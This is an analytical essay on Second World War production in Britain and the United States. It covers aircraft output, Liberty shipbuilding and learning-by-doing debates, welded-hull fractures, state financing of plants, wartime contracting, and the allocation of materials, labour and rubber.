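| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 1,830 | 3.8 |
| 1937 | 2,218 | 6.5 |
| 1938 | 2,828 | 9.8 |
| 1939 | 7,940 | 28.9 |
| 1940 | 15,049 | 58.8 |
| 1941 | 20,094 | 87 |
| 1942 | 23,672 | 133 |
| 1943 | 26,263 | 185 |
| 1944 | 26,461 | 208 |

British output by weight grew about 55-fold in eight years, while US output grew 64-fold in five. British growth was fastest in 1939, when output nearly trebled, and the country was at peace for the first eight months of that year.

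Output had risen slowly before then because the aircraft firms were switching from biplanes to all-metal monoplanes and had too few draughtsmen to finish the designs. Much of their factory space was underused until late 1938. Ritchie argues that more workers, more machine tools or the higher defence spending that Winston Churchill demanded would have produced few extra modern aircraft in 1937 or 1938. If so, political pressure could not have shortened this part of the lag much, though it could have shortened the part caused by the ministry's hesitation over engine orders.

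Nearly all the new plant that contributed to the rise in 1940 had been approved before the war. Even Chester, with parts from Weybridge, took more than a year to deliver an aircraft, so a factory approved after September 1939 could hardly have helped by the following summer. State money increased the airframe firms' floor space by 140% between August 1938 and June 1940. Aluminium supply also depended on earlier planning. In early 1940 a shortage of extrusions, the long shaped sections used in airframes, was so severe that the industry almost stopped taking on workers. Monthly output of extrusions rose from 1,739 tons in November 1939 to 2,975 tons in October 1940, as capacity the ministry had mostly planned in 1939 came into use.

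It is harder to say what share of the extra aircraft this plant accounts for, because the same factories also worked longer hours and ran down their stocks that summer.

### Beaverbrook's emergency drive

Within days of becoming prime minister in May 1940, Churchill moved aircraft production from the Air Ministry to a new Ministry of Aircraft Production under Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner. Officials had just agreed to concentrate on five types already in large-scale production, including the Spitfire and the Hurricane, at least until the end of September. *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, describes how these types could take materials, parts and workers from all the others, regardless of the consequences. Sir Wilfrid Freeman, who had run production at the Air Ministry, had already proposed delaying the new heavy bombers, so the idea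 was not entirely Beaverbrook's.

The drive worked largely by using up work in progress. Factories had built up a reserve of materials and half-finished parts, so for a while they could finish aircraft faster than they started new ones. They also made fewer spare parts. In December 1939 the Air Ministry had told firms to devote 15 to 20% of output to spares, but during the Battle of Britain spares fell below 6% of aircraft production, and to about 2% for the Wellington. Beaverbrook's ministry also moved 468 machine tools out of factories being equipped for the Hercules, a newer engine, to help raise output of the older Mercury and Pegasus engines from 150 to 200 a week.

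Deliveries of new fighters rose from 256 in April to 467 in September, more than enough to cover losses. Repairs grew even faster, from 177 aircraft a month in the second quarter to 660 in the third, and repaired machines made up nearly 40% of the Spitfires and Hurricanes that reached the RAF in August and September. The expansion of repair was the drive's most durable gain. The Air Ministry had created the repair organisation, but it ran far below capacity until Beaverbrook's ministry took it over and enlarged it.

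New production could not keep up the pace, and output by weight fell by 12% in the last quarter of 1940. This was partly because stocks had been emptied, but managers had also cut working hours for fear of exhausting their workers, and German bombers had hit Supermarine in September. The ministry then scattered production among many small sites, which protected it from bombing but made it harder to manage. The official history describes the disruption from the drive itself as brief, and does not attribute the shortage of heavy bombers in later years to it. The ministry restored the suspended types to its plans within about two months, and the new bombers also had development problems. Beaverbrook's drive also encouraged unrealistic planning. A programme of October 1940 called for 2,782 aircraft a month by December 1941, when the industry was averaging about 1,780.

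### Preparation or emergency?

The monthly figures allow a rough test of whether emergency methods mattered more than earlier preparation. Firms delivered 860 aircraft in March 1940 and 1,081 in April, before the new ministry existed. In May, when Beaverbrook was in office for only the second half of the month, they delivered nearly 50% more than in March. Deliveries averaged about 1,540 a month from July to September. So roughly three-fifths of the rise from March to the summer had happened by May, and pre-war plants still building up their output must account for some of the rest.

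Total deliveries understate what the drive achieved, because its purpose was to get more fighters into the air within weeks, and it did. In the summer of 1940, getting aircraft a few months sooner may have been worth more than a larger output in 1941. But the drive is weak evidence of how fast an industry can expand, because it relied on factories and stocks that had taken years to build up. Production seemed to rise so quickly in 1940 partly because Britain had done some of the slow work in peacetime. Counting from May 1940 leaves out that work, just as counting from Pearl Harbor leaves out earlier preparation in the United States.

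Early preparation did not guarantee early output, as Castle Bromwich showed, and it could also commit factories to the wrong product. When the first shadow airframe plants started production in 1938, the Battle bomber assigned to Austin was already obsolete, but Austin still built about 1,000. The plants approved in 1938 and 1939 did much better. Ritchie's main explanation is that aircraft design began to change more slowly, so improved versions of the types that appeared in those years stayed useful until 1945. The planners had not foreseen this and had expected newer fighters to replace the Spitfire in 1941.

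## New shipyards and the Liberty ship

Cargo ships went out of date more slowly than aircraft, so American planners could build new shipyards around a design that was already old. They needed new yards because there were so few to convert. The country had 10 yards able to build ocean-going ships in 1937 and 40 by the end of 1941, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1945* (1945). *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), by the Senate's Truman Committee, puts the number at 81 in June 1943. By then the expansion had cost $552 million, most of it paid by the government.

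Employment in American shipyards, including those working for the Navy, rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*. Employment on the Pacific coast grew 32-fold in three and a half years, so nearly everyone in the new yards there was new to the industry.

### An old British design

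In September 1940 a group of British shipbuilders came to the United States with plans for a freighter and authority to order sixty, as Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* recounts. Early in 1941 the US government told the Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding, to build 200 emergency ships. The Commission adapted a British coal-burning tramp steamer whose basic design was at least 25 years old. The result was the Liberty ship, which was 441 feet long and could carry about 10,800 tons at 11 knots.

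The Commission was already building faster and better cargo ships, but it chose the old design partly because the plans existed and partly because the ship used an old-fashioned piston steam engine. Manufacturers could make this engine without taking turbines and diesels away from the Navy's warships, so the planners avoided a shortage that might have taken years to overcome. They also adopted a policy of "no changes", which the Army could never have applied to its bombers.

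### How the yards worked

Building contractors ran some of the new yards. Henry Kaiser, whose company had helped build the Hoover Dam, ran seven yards on the west coast. Bechtel, another contractor, directed the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles, where no yard had built a large ship for 20 years. These firms knew how to organise a huge site, which was much of the job in 1941. But Rheem Manufacturing, which had never built ships, had trouble managing a new yard at Providence, Rhode Island, and Kaiser's organisation took over the yard in 1943.

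The contractors could choose empty land and design each yard around a single product. In most yards, steel entered on the inland side and passed through a large area where workers assembled it into hull sections (Thompson, 1997, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). The sections moved by rail or crane to the slipways, the sloping berths where workers joined them into a hull and launched it. The ship then moved to a nearby dock for painting, wiring and rigging, and workers usually laid the next keel on the empty slipway within a day.

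Building sections elsewhere mattered because the slipways limited a yard's output:

ships launched per year = number of slipways × 365 ÷ days each ship spends on the slipway

A yard with 12 slipways that needs 60 days for each hull can launch 73 ships a year. If it cuts that to 30 days by doing more of the work inland, it can launch 146, provided the government allots it enough steel. The best yards had cranes that could lift 80 tons, compared with the usual 20, so they could build a whole deckhouse on land before laying the keel.

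Welding made these large sections easier to build. Riveting requires thousands of holes that workers have to punch, drill and line up exactly, while welders join the plates along their edges. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct labour. Workers could also turn a section on the ground to put the seam in a convenient position, which made hand welding easier and let machines do some of the welding.

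A beginner could learn to weld one sort of seam on one sort of section without learning the rest of the shipbuilder's trade. Edgar Kaiser, Henry's son, who ran the Oregon Shipbuilding Corporation, told senators that such yards depended on repeating the same operations in the same order. He said that a single ship out of sequence could leave five or six thousand people with nothing to do.

Workers also improved production methods, though the recorded savings were modest. One worker proposed a double-edged die for cutting pipe, which saved 432 hours on every hull. From August 1942 to the end of 1944, the Commission's yards credited more than 3,000 such suggestions with saving 31 million hours, or about 2% of the hours spent on Liberty ships alone. Managers and engineers presumably found larger savings, which these figures do not include.

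### Building times

Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 standard Liberty ships and 119 variants, such as tankers and colliers. The 2,404 ships that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had counted by October 1944 each took an average of 604,000 hours of labour and 62 days from keel-laying to delivery.

The nine yards that each built at least 100 ships needed 51% as many hours for their tenth group of ten ships as for their first. The Bureau reported 41% because it compared their tenth group with the first group at all the yards, including some very inefficient ones.

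| Ships, in order of delivery at each yard | Yards | Hours per ship | Days from keel to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | Nine | 1,067,000 | 205 |
| 41st to 50th | The same nine | 663,000 | 59 |
| 91st to 100th | The same nine | 540,000 | 51 |
| 191st to 200th | The four largest | 396,000 | 32 |
| 291st to 300th | The four largest | 384,000 | 36 |

Over the first hundred ships, building time fell by three-quarters while labour hours per ship fell by only half. This is partly because building time is counted from when workers lay the keel, so moving work off the slipway to an earlier stage shortens it even if the ship takes just as much labour. Labour hours are therefore a better measure of efficiency than building time, which is more useful for working out how many ships a slipway could launch.

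The most famous Liberty ship, the Robert E. Peary, is a poor guide to how fast even her own yard normally built ships. In November 1942 Kaiser's Richmond No. 2 yard in California launched her less than five days after laying her keel, and delivered her in seven. Thompson calls this a publicity stunt under exceptional circumstances. The yard's next fastest ship took 25 days, and its average over 351 ships was 41. The Bureau gives the shortest time for any Liberty ship as 21 days, at another yard, so it seems to have left out the Peary.

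The average labour hours per ship varied greatly between yards. The Bureau labels the yards only by letter, but the number of ships each one built identifies several of them. Kaiser's Richmond No. 2 had the lowest average, at 413,000 hours, followed by Oregon Shipbuilding at 438,000. The highest was 2,261,000 hours, at a yard that built 11 ships before switching to another type.

The number of ships a yard had already built explains only part of the difference between yards in hours per ship. Averages for the first ten ships already ranged from 740,000 hours to 2,347,000. The yard with the lowest figure went on to average 478,000 hours over 126 ships, while Calship averaged 559,000 over 306 standard ships. The Bureau also credits room to expand, heavy cranes and all-welded construction. Management probably mattered as well. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and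 Farmer, 2020) cites a wartime study by Searle, which found that the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard.

### The first ships and the unfinished yards

The average for the first ten ships is high partly because many yards began building ships before the yards were finished. Calship started work on its site in January 1941, laid its first keel that May and delivered the ship in February 1942. Three and a half months after laying its first keel, the yard at South Portland, Maine, had received five of its seven cranes, and only three worked. Workers there were building two of the four ships under construction largely by manual welding. Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress that it took about a year to put in a yard and "get really producing".

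The whole programme took longer than that. Deliveries of all the Commission's ships rose from 198,000 tons of carrying capacity in January 1942 to 1.6 million in April 1943, and stayed near that level until a peak of 2.1 million in December. The adjustment lag was therefore about 27 months, counted from the start of the emergency programme in January 1941. This is shorter than Willow Run's 39 or 40 months, but the estimate is less exact because the government kept raising its targets. For much of that time, German submarines sank ships faster than the yards could replace them. In July 1942 the American merchant fleet was slightly smaller than when the country had entered the war.

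### The ships that cracked

On the night of 16 January 1943 the Schenectady, a new tanker from a Kaiser yard in Portland, Oregon, broke in two at the dock in still water, according to TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*. Eight standard Liberty ships had already suffered serious fractures. In April 1943 the government set up a Board of Investigation, which reviewed 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types.

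The number of failures depends on how bad a crack must be to count. Of those ships, 970 fractured somewhere. Only 25 had a complete fracture of the main deck or bottom, eight of those sank, and 26 people died in all, according to Cushing (2016), in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*. For Liberties alone, Thompson counts 103 ships with a fracture that sank or endangered them and another 291 with a lesser one that could have spread, together about 15% of the fleet. In 1944 Time reported serious failures in only 62 of the first 1,917 Liberties, but many of those ships had not been at sea for long.

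The Board concluded that the fractures began at notches in steel that was notch-sensitive at the temperatures in which the ships sailed. A notch is any sharp corner or flaw where stress concentrates, such as a hatch corner or a bad weld. In the cold, notch-sensitive steel cracks there suddenly instead of stretching. The standards of the time did not screen out this kind of steel. A wartime tanker broke in 1948, and according to a letter published with Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, nobody had recognised notch sensitivity as an important quality of steel when the ship was built. The Board also examined the stresses that cooling welds leave in a hull, which had been suspected early on, and found that they did not contribute materially.

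Welding also let cracks travel further. In a riveted hull a crack often stops at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is close to a single piece of steel. When the ore ship Belle Isle split across the deck in February 1943, riveted seams in its sides kept it from breaking apart.

The remedies were fairly simple. Designers changed the details where cracks tended to start, and all the yards had adopted the changes by May 1943, four months after the Schenectady broke. A second round of changes followed in early 1944. On ships already in service, repairers fitted riveted straps over slots in the hull to stop cracks from spreading further. Thompson estimates that the first round cut the chance of a fracture within two and a half years from about a third to a tenth for a Calship vessel built with 350,000 hours of direct labour. The Board credited structural changes, better design and better workmanship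 with ending the epidemic of fractures, but in 1946 it still considered the steel specifications too lax.

It is harder to say how much haste was to blame. The American Bureau of Shipping, which co-ordinated inspections, told the yards in early 1942 that "early completion of serviceable ships is of greater national importance" than full durability. Some welders, paid bonuses for speed, filled joints with loose pieces of metal and covered them with a thin weld. At Calship, ships built with fewer hours were more likely to crack, even after allowing for design changes and for when the yard laid them down. But those ships may also have had more machine welding, which produced many weak joints in late 1942, so the low hours do not necessarily mean that workers were careless. Slower building would not have improved the steel. The larger risk was using a fairly new method on thousands of ships before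 anyone understood how a welded hull behaves in the cold.

### Experience or equipment

Economists have often cited the Liberty yards as the clearest case of learning by doing, in which output per worker rises as a firm makes more of the same thing. In 1965 Leonard Rapping estimated that each doubling of a yard's experience went with 11 to 34% more output from the same number of slipways and hours of work. He used slipways to measure capital because he had no better data. The number of slipways at each yard hardly changed during the war, so his estimate of the effect of experience included almost all of the gains from new machinery.

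Thompson found the missing investment records in the National Archives. Calship's original slipways and workshops accounted for only about a third of the investment the government eventually authorised there. In January 1942, after the yard had laid 19 keels, the government approved $2.8 million for improvements including a larger assembly area and automatic welding. In June, after 50 keels, it approved another $1.9 million for bigger cranes and more welding equipment. Thompson concluded in a working paper that capital, longer running hours, lower quality and the unfinished state of the early yard explained virtually all of the rise in output per worker, with lower quality accounting for only a small part.

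That conclusion is probably too strong. At Calship, experience and capital rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. In an equation like Rapping's, the coefficient on experience is 0.30, and replacing experience with capital gives a coefficient of 0.34. Thompson argues that experience is standing in for capital, but the reverse is equally possible. He answers that the yard got new equipment when Washington ordered more ships, not because managers had gradually discovered what they lacked. This makes it less likely that learning caused the investment, but workers could still have been learning as the new equipment arrived.

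The published article, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001), is more cautious. It finds that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data, and that part of the yards' measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality. Lafond and colleagues take the article to show that earlier work largely overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from more capital. So equipment probably explains more than half of the gain once credited to experience, though one yard's records aren't enough to establish the exact share.

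### New organisations and a single product

The yards show that a new organisation can reach high output in about two years, even with managers and workers who are mostly new to the trade. But they started with a proven ship design, an engine that other firms knew how to make, contractors used to very large projects and a customer that would take every hull. Some yards still did badly, which the government could tolerate because others were building the same ship.

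Having many yards build one design also made it easier to spread improvements. Officials could compare hours per ship directly, and Vickery went from yard to yard telling managers what other yards were doing better. The knowledge seems to have survived heavy staff turnover, which the Monthly Labor Review (1944) described as characteristic of the industry. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, finds that the yards lost little, and perhaps nothing, of what they had learned. This would make sense if most of the knowledge was in the layout, the tools and the order of work, which remained when workers left.

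The standard design was also restrictive. When the Army needed troopships, a yard usually finished a Liberty as a cargo vessel and sent it to another yard, which tore out part of the new work and converted the ship for about $300,000. This was wasteful for the same reason as the aircraft modification centres, but it kept production going at the main yards.

In 1944 several yards changed to the Victory ship, a faster freighter with a turbine. At three of these yards, the first five ships of one version took an average of 1.1 million labour hours each, about as many as the big yards had needed for their first Liberties. A second version, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls "practically a sister ship to the Liberty", took far fewer. One yard built both, and its first five ships took an average of 1,140,000 hours each in the first version and 595,000 in the second. The Bureau attributes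 the lower figure for the second version to its similarity to the Liberty, which let yards use methods they had already developed. Some of the gap may instead come from the different engines, or from which version the yard built first.

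## How the state paid for plants and allocated materials and workers

A firm that built a bomber plant in 1940 could not know how long the orders would last. After the First World War, the military had suddenly cancelled its contracts, and firms that had expanded to fill them lost heavily. Many owners therefore preferred to wait, which delayed construction and lengthened the adjustment lag. The American government shortened this delay by taking on most of the risk. It had more trouble allocating metal, parts and workers among programmes whose managers all called them urgent.

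### Who would own the plants

Officials first expected private investors to pay for the new plants. Jesse Jones, who ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the government's main lending agency, predicted this in 1940. *The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason, 2020) describes how the government tried to encourage this investment and why most of the attempts disappointed.

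The US government let firms write off an approved plant against tax at 20% a year, instead of the usual 5% for buildings and 10% for equipment. The scheme covered $6.5 billion of investment, about a fifth of all private fixed investment during the war. But most of it went to safe projects with an obvious peacetime use, which firms would probably have built anyway. Under another scheme, a firm borrowed the money for a plant and the government repaid it in 60 monthly instalments. The payments began only when the plant was finished, so the firm and its bank carried the risk during construction. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation could also lend directly, but few war plants qualified, because the law allowed loans only where private lenders would not lend and repayment was reasonably certain.

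In August 1940 the RFC set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, which could build and own plants. Wright Aeronautical, an early case, needed more capacity to fill an order for 12,000 aircraft engines. The RFC had proposed a loan that Wright would repay out of the price of each engine. This would have left Wright with the debt if the orders stopped, while if they continued the government would in effect have bought Wright a factory. The subsidiary solved both problems by owning the plant and leasing it to Wright for a dollar a year.

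This removed the delay caused by bargaining over who would bear the loss if the war ended early. The Corporation was not short of money either. John Snyder, one of its executives, recalled in an interview quoted by American Affairs that it had "carte blanche in drawing on the Treasury". The Corporation spent $7.8 billion by the end of 1945, including just over $3 billion on the aircraft industry, and owned about a third of the plant and equipment built during the war. By the end of the war it held 10 to 12% of the country's industrial capacity, according to SNAC's *Defense Plant Corporation*, an archive's description of the Corporation's records.

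Public funding did not guarantee enough capacity when forecasts of demand were too low. Time's *More Aluminum* reported that the RFC put $250 million into new aluminium plants in 1941 because everyone involved had "badly under-guessed" how much the country would need. The magazine thought that even the capacity expected by 1943 would probably be too small.

The Corporation also gave the wary machine-tool makers a reason to expand early. It ordered standard tools before anyone knew who would use them, and advanced 30% of the price. If the maker found a buyer, it returned the advance. If it didn't, the Corporation paid the other 70% and stored the tool. Out of nearly $2 billion of orders, only $23 million worth of tools went into storage, and the Corporation later sold most of those. A writer cited by Bossie and Mason estimates that the scheme cut six months from the production of a four-engined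 bomber.

The military's guarantees for bank loans to its suppliers were similarly cheap. They covered $10.3 billion of lending, with losses of about 0.06%. Losses were low because the main risk was that the government would stop buying, which was largely its own decision. A private company that wants its suppliers to expand can offer the same guarantee, but it has less control over whether it will still want the goods.

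### Contracts without a known price

Even with a plant available, a firm had to agree on a price for something it had never made. *Renegotiation and Procurement*, which Marbury and Bowie wrote while both were War Department lawyers, compares wartime pricing to a game in which everyone wore a blindfold. Under a fixed price, a supplier would ask for enough to cover every possible mishap, an official would refuse, and production would wait while they argued.

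A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract avoided the argument by repaying the supplier's audited costs and adding a fee agreed in advance. A firm that expects an order to cost $10 million and accepts a fee of $400,000 earns that fee whether the work costs $9 million or $12 million. The firm can therefore start at once, and a design change halfway through won't ruin it, but it has little reason to save money. Most aircraft contracts took this form, and by the end of the war the law limited the fee to 4%, as Ilzetzki notes.

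The War Department wanted a contract that was as quick to sign but rewarded suppliers for cutting costs. In March 1942 it authorised contracts with a provisional price, which the two sides would revise once they knew from an early production run what the work cost. After the revision, the supplier kept whatever it saved. Marbury and Bowie thought this combined the advantages of both kinds of contract, provided the revision came early enough.

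Congress wanted stricter limits on profits, as reports of huge profits had angered the public. In March 1942 the House voted 70 to 8 to cap profits at 6%. The military objected, and the law that passed in April instead required officials to renegotiate any contract that seemed likely to produce excessive profits. They had until three years after the war to take back money they had already paid. A firm that cut its costs late in a contract could therefore lose part of the saving, which weakened the incentive the War Department had tried to preserve.

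Renegotiation lowered the average pretax margin of the firms it covered from 18.5% of sales to 10.8%, according to figures in *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010). Some owners fought it, including James Lincoln, whose company made welding equipment for the shipyards. He objected to the whole procedure when the Navy called him to Washington in 1943. His company had to refund $3.25 million for 1942, but this cost it only about $600,000 after tax, because wartime taxes would have taken most of the money anyway. The limits on profit probably mattered more for politics than for the budget, since they made it easier to defend contracts that officials had signed in a hurry. Profits were a fairly small part of what munitions cost the government, according to *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, an article of the time.

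### Bans on civilian goods

Even with cheap plants and safe contracts, carmakers had little reason to stop selling cars. In 1940 the car industry used more steel, rubber and nickel than any other civilian industry. William Knudsen negotiated a voluntary 20% cut in car production in April 1941, but he measured it against a year of record output, so the firms lost little. Officials held back from deeper cuts partly because they feared workers would lose their jobs before the defence plants were ready to hire them.

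After the compulsory cut that August, the government extended the method to other industries. Wanek reports that by the end of 1942 it had issued about 60 orders restricting nearly 1,000 consumer products. Bans freed metal and labour. They also protected firms from losing customers to rivals. A carmaker that stopped making cars on its own would have faced that loss, and money could not easily have solved the problem. Because every carmaker had to stop in the same month, none lost customers to the others.

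### How the priority ratings failed

The government first tried to direct materials with a priority system, which set the order in which suppliers had to fill contracts. Officials rated contracts from A-1, the most urgent, down to A-10 and then through the B and C grades. A steel mill had to fill an A-1 order for tank steel before an A-2 order.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain how the ratings lost their meaning. An official who gave a contract a low rating might be blamed if it ran late, but he faced no penalty for giving a high one, so officials gave out A-1 ratings freely. Main contractors could rate their orders to subcontractors, and they had the same motive. Once most orders were A-1, mills could no longer use the rating to decide what to make first. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added ratings above those. Officials and contractors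 overused each new top grade in the same way.

More careful officials could not have fixed this, because a rating set an order's place in the queue but did not limit how much the customer could ask for. Top-rated orders alone could exceed the mills' entire output. Among orders with the same rating, suppliers had to fill the earliest first, which encouraged customers to order early and to order too much. A plant that had once run out of copper would also keep a reserve, which left less for other plants and gave them a reason to hoard too. Investigators found steel in some shipyards that the builders could not use for 18 months, while other yards urgently needed it for anti-submarine ships.

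That example comes from *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war agencies. It also reports that in the summer and autumn of 1942 scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, shut down for short periods because materials had stopped arriving. In some cases the country had enough metal, but some of it was in the wrong factory.

The War Production Board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, under which manufacturers reported their orders and stocks to Washington and the Board decided what each plant could buy. In October 1942 it became compulsory for some 10,000 large contractors. The reports exposed a lot of hoarded material, but the Board had too few staff to make decisions for thousands of factories, and the military disliked the plan. The Board began replacing the plan within weeks.

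### Cutting the programme to a possible size

No method of allocating steel could work while the military ordered more than the economy could make. In January 1942 the Board added up the services' plans for the year and got about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of about $40 billion. The excess orders led contractors to hire workers and buy machines for work they could not complete. Suppliers of parts and metal expanded to serve them, which took still more workers and machines. Output also became unbalanced, because factories ran ahead of schedule on easy items and fell behind on hard ones, although a usable weapon often needed both.

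This was the background to the feasibility dispute between the military and the economists Nathan and Kuznets. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* described Nathan in 1942 as "an all-out expansionist even in the early days of defense", but he objected that a target far beyond reach would reduce the number of finished weapons.

The goals kept changing. The Army's own supply programme for 1942 was $62 billion in February, $45 billion in April and $38 billion at the end of May. It rose to $40 billion in September and fell to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered. On 6 October Nathan told the Board that the plans for 1943, which had reached $115 billion, were impossible. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise them, and after several rounds the total fell to about $80 billion.

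The armed services had fought the cuts to production goals, and they were right that a high goal can spur people on. But by the autumn of 1942, higher goals could not increase the supply of copper. The cuts also came just before the year in which output rose most in dollar terms, so they evidently did not hold production back. It is harder to show that they caused the rise, because many plants begun in 1941 came into use at the same time.

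### The Controlled Materials Plan

In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had been working for the military, to find a better way to allocate materials. Eberstadt put the competing factions in a locked room with advisers from Britain, which already allocated its steel, and produced the Controlled Materials Plan. The Board announced the plan on 2 November. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, which nearly every weapon needed.

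Each quarter the agencies responsible for the main programmes, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much of each metal they wanted. The Board compared the requests with what the mills could supply and gave each agency a fixed amount of each. The agency had to fit its programme to those amounts and divide the metal among its main contractors, who passed on shares to their subcontractors. Every order to a mill carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration coupon. Anyone who cheated could be sent to prison for a year.

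Suppose the mills can supply 1,000 tons of steel in a quarter, and three agencies ask for 1,250 tons.

| Agency | Asks for | Receives | What it can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 600 tons for 200 trucks | 510 tons | 170 trucks |
| Maritime Commission | 400 tons for 20 barges | 340 tons | 17 barges |
| Civilian supply | 250 tons for 250 pumps | 150 tons | 150 pumps |

The Army gives its 510 tons to a truck maker, which keeps 340 tons for frames and bodies and passes 170 tons to the firm that makes its axles. Each truck needs a ton of steel for axles, so both firms have enough for 170 trucks. Under the priority ratings, all 1,250 tons of orders might have held the top rating, and the mills would still have left 250 tons unfilled, without anyone choosing which. The truck maker might have received steel for 200 frames while the axle maker received enough for 120 sets, leaving 80 trucks without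 axles.

For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the War Production Board expected the mills to make only 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, somewhat more than that, and the agencies passed on 15.9 million to their contractors.

The plan was simpler than what it replaced, because the Board no longer had to decide what each factory should get. But it did not cover parts such as valves, motors and bearings, which by then were often scarcer than metal, so a shipyard could have all its steel and still be waiting for valves. From February 1943 the Board therefore approved delivery schedules for the scarcest parts, and could freeze a schedule to stop other orders from being moved ahead of those already on it.

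Landon-Lane and Rockoff make a strong case that the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to explain the huge output of 1943, for which historians have often credited it. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Copper production peaked in June and aluminium production in October. The agencies also left part of their allotments unused, which suggests that the metals were no longer desperately short. The plan was not fully enforced even once it was in place, since the office that allocated aluminium for aircraft kept what one account calls a "double set of books" for a time.

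The timing evidence suggests that the shortages eased mainly because new mills opened and the military cut its orders, though it can't show how production would have gone if the priority ratings had stayed in place through 1943 and 1944. A government that wanted to copy the wartime system would learn more from the 1942 argument over total production goals than from the rationing scheme that followed.

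### Where the workers came from

The government could ration metal more easily than labour, because workers could quit. It never assigned most civilians to jobs. It froze wages at their March 1942 level and required approval for increases, which limited how far employers could outbid one another for workers. Draft boards exempted some men whose work was important to the war effort, and the War Manpower Commission tried to steer workers towards key plants, with some success on the west coast.

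Many of the new workers came from the five million who had been unemployed in 1941, and many others were women who had not held factory jobs before. In sparsely populated places, migrants filled the new plants. When DuPont began building an explosives plant near a small town in southern Indiana, so many job seekers arrived that the town's population rose from 800 to 15,000, and others moved into nearby towns.

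Longer hours added labour without recruiting. A plant that moves from a 40-hour week to a 48-hour week gets a fifth more working time from the same staff. At Willow Run in 1944, shifts came to 54 hours a week for each worker. The armed forces drew on the same population, so every increase in their size made the production targets harder to meet. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) links a key decision about their size to the feasibility dispute.

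Economists disagree about how much slack the economy had in 1941, meaning workers and plant it could use without taking them from something else. Ilzetzki cites a study by Gordon and Krenn that finds no excess capacity left by 1941. *Full Tide of War* dates the end of the slack to between the spring and autumn of 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's statistics point the same way, since munitions output grew faster in months when more people were out of work. That is weak evidence, though, because unemployment was falling in the same months that the programme slowed as it neared its targets.

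Both sides may be partly right, because an economy can be short of one resource while another sits idle. In 1941 machine tools and aluminium were scarce while millions of people had no job. Without those unemployed workers, more people would have had to leave civilian work in 1942. An AI build-out that began at full employment would lack that reserve and would have to attract electricians and machinists from other employers.

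### Rubber

Neither contracts nor rationing could quickly end the shortage of rubber, which trucks, aircraft and tanks all needed. The United States grew almost no rubber, and Japan's entry into the war cut off more than 90% of American imports of natural rubber.

The US government could have prepared for a rubber shortage by amassing a large stockpile, planting guayule (a desert shrub that yields rubber) or building factories for synthetic rubber, which Germany and the Soviet Union already made. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* finds that by Pearl Harbor the government had done little or nothing on any of these. According to the abstract, Jesse Jones in particular was to blame for delaying the stockpile and the synthetic plants. A stockpile would have been the easiest of the three, because the Allies controlled the world's sources of natural rubber throughout the prewar years,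 as the CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* points out.

In July 1942 the country had 578,000 tons of natural rubber and expected to import another 53,000 by the start of 1944. Military and other essential needs over those eighteen months were 842,000 tons, which allowed for no new tyres for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to supply the remaining 211,000 tons, and the factories could make very little in 1942. If the factories fell four months behind schedule, there would not be enough rubber for both the armed forces and essential civilian transport.

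That September a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch found agencies obstructing one another. One office had needed six weeks to get technical data from another, and nobody had obtained the information on synthetic rubber that the Soviet Union had offered. The committee recommended nationwide petrol rationing, mainly so that people would drive less and wear out fewer tyres. Roosevelt had a single director put in charge of rubber, and the Defense Plant Corporation spent about $700 million on 51 plants. By 1945 synthetic rubber output was more than thirty times its 1941 level.

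The urgent programme created a synthetic rubber industry within a few years, but it could not supply rubber in 1942. It also delayed some warships and aviation-fuel refineries, because the rubber plants needed the same valves and heat exchangers. Several months of rubber purchases in 1940 would have helped more than almost anything the rubber director could order two years later. The rubber shortage also reduced productivity across manufacturing.

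### Business leadership or public finance

Popular histories such as Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* give much of the credit for war production to business leaders. Bossie and Mason give more credit to the state. They think the faster an economy must change, the larger the state's part has to be. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare 1942 to the California gold rush, in which people rushed into a new activity because it paid. After-tax company profits rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, had drawn criticism for expanding too slowly, but built new plants once the Defense Plant Corporation offered good profits at little risk.

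These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the state provided the money and private firms supplied nearly all the managers and engineers. Henry Kaiser, the best-known entrepreneur of the war, borrowed $300 million from the government's Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) for his shipyards and factories, according to Macmillan's *Financing the War*, a textbook chapter. Officials probably could not have run Chrysler's tank plant or Boeing's assembly lines better than the firms did.

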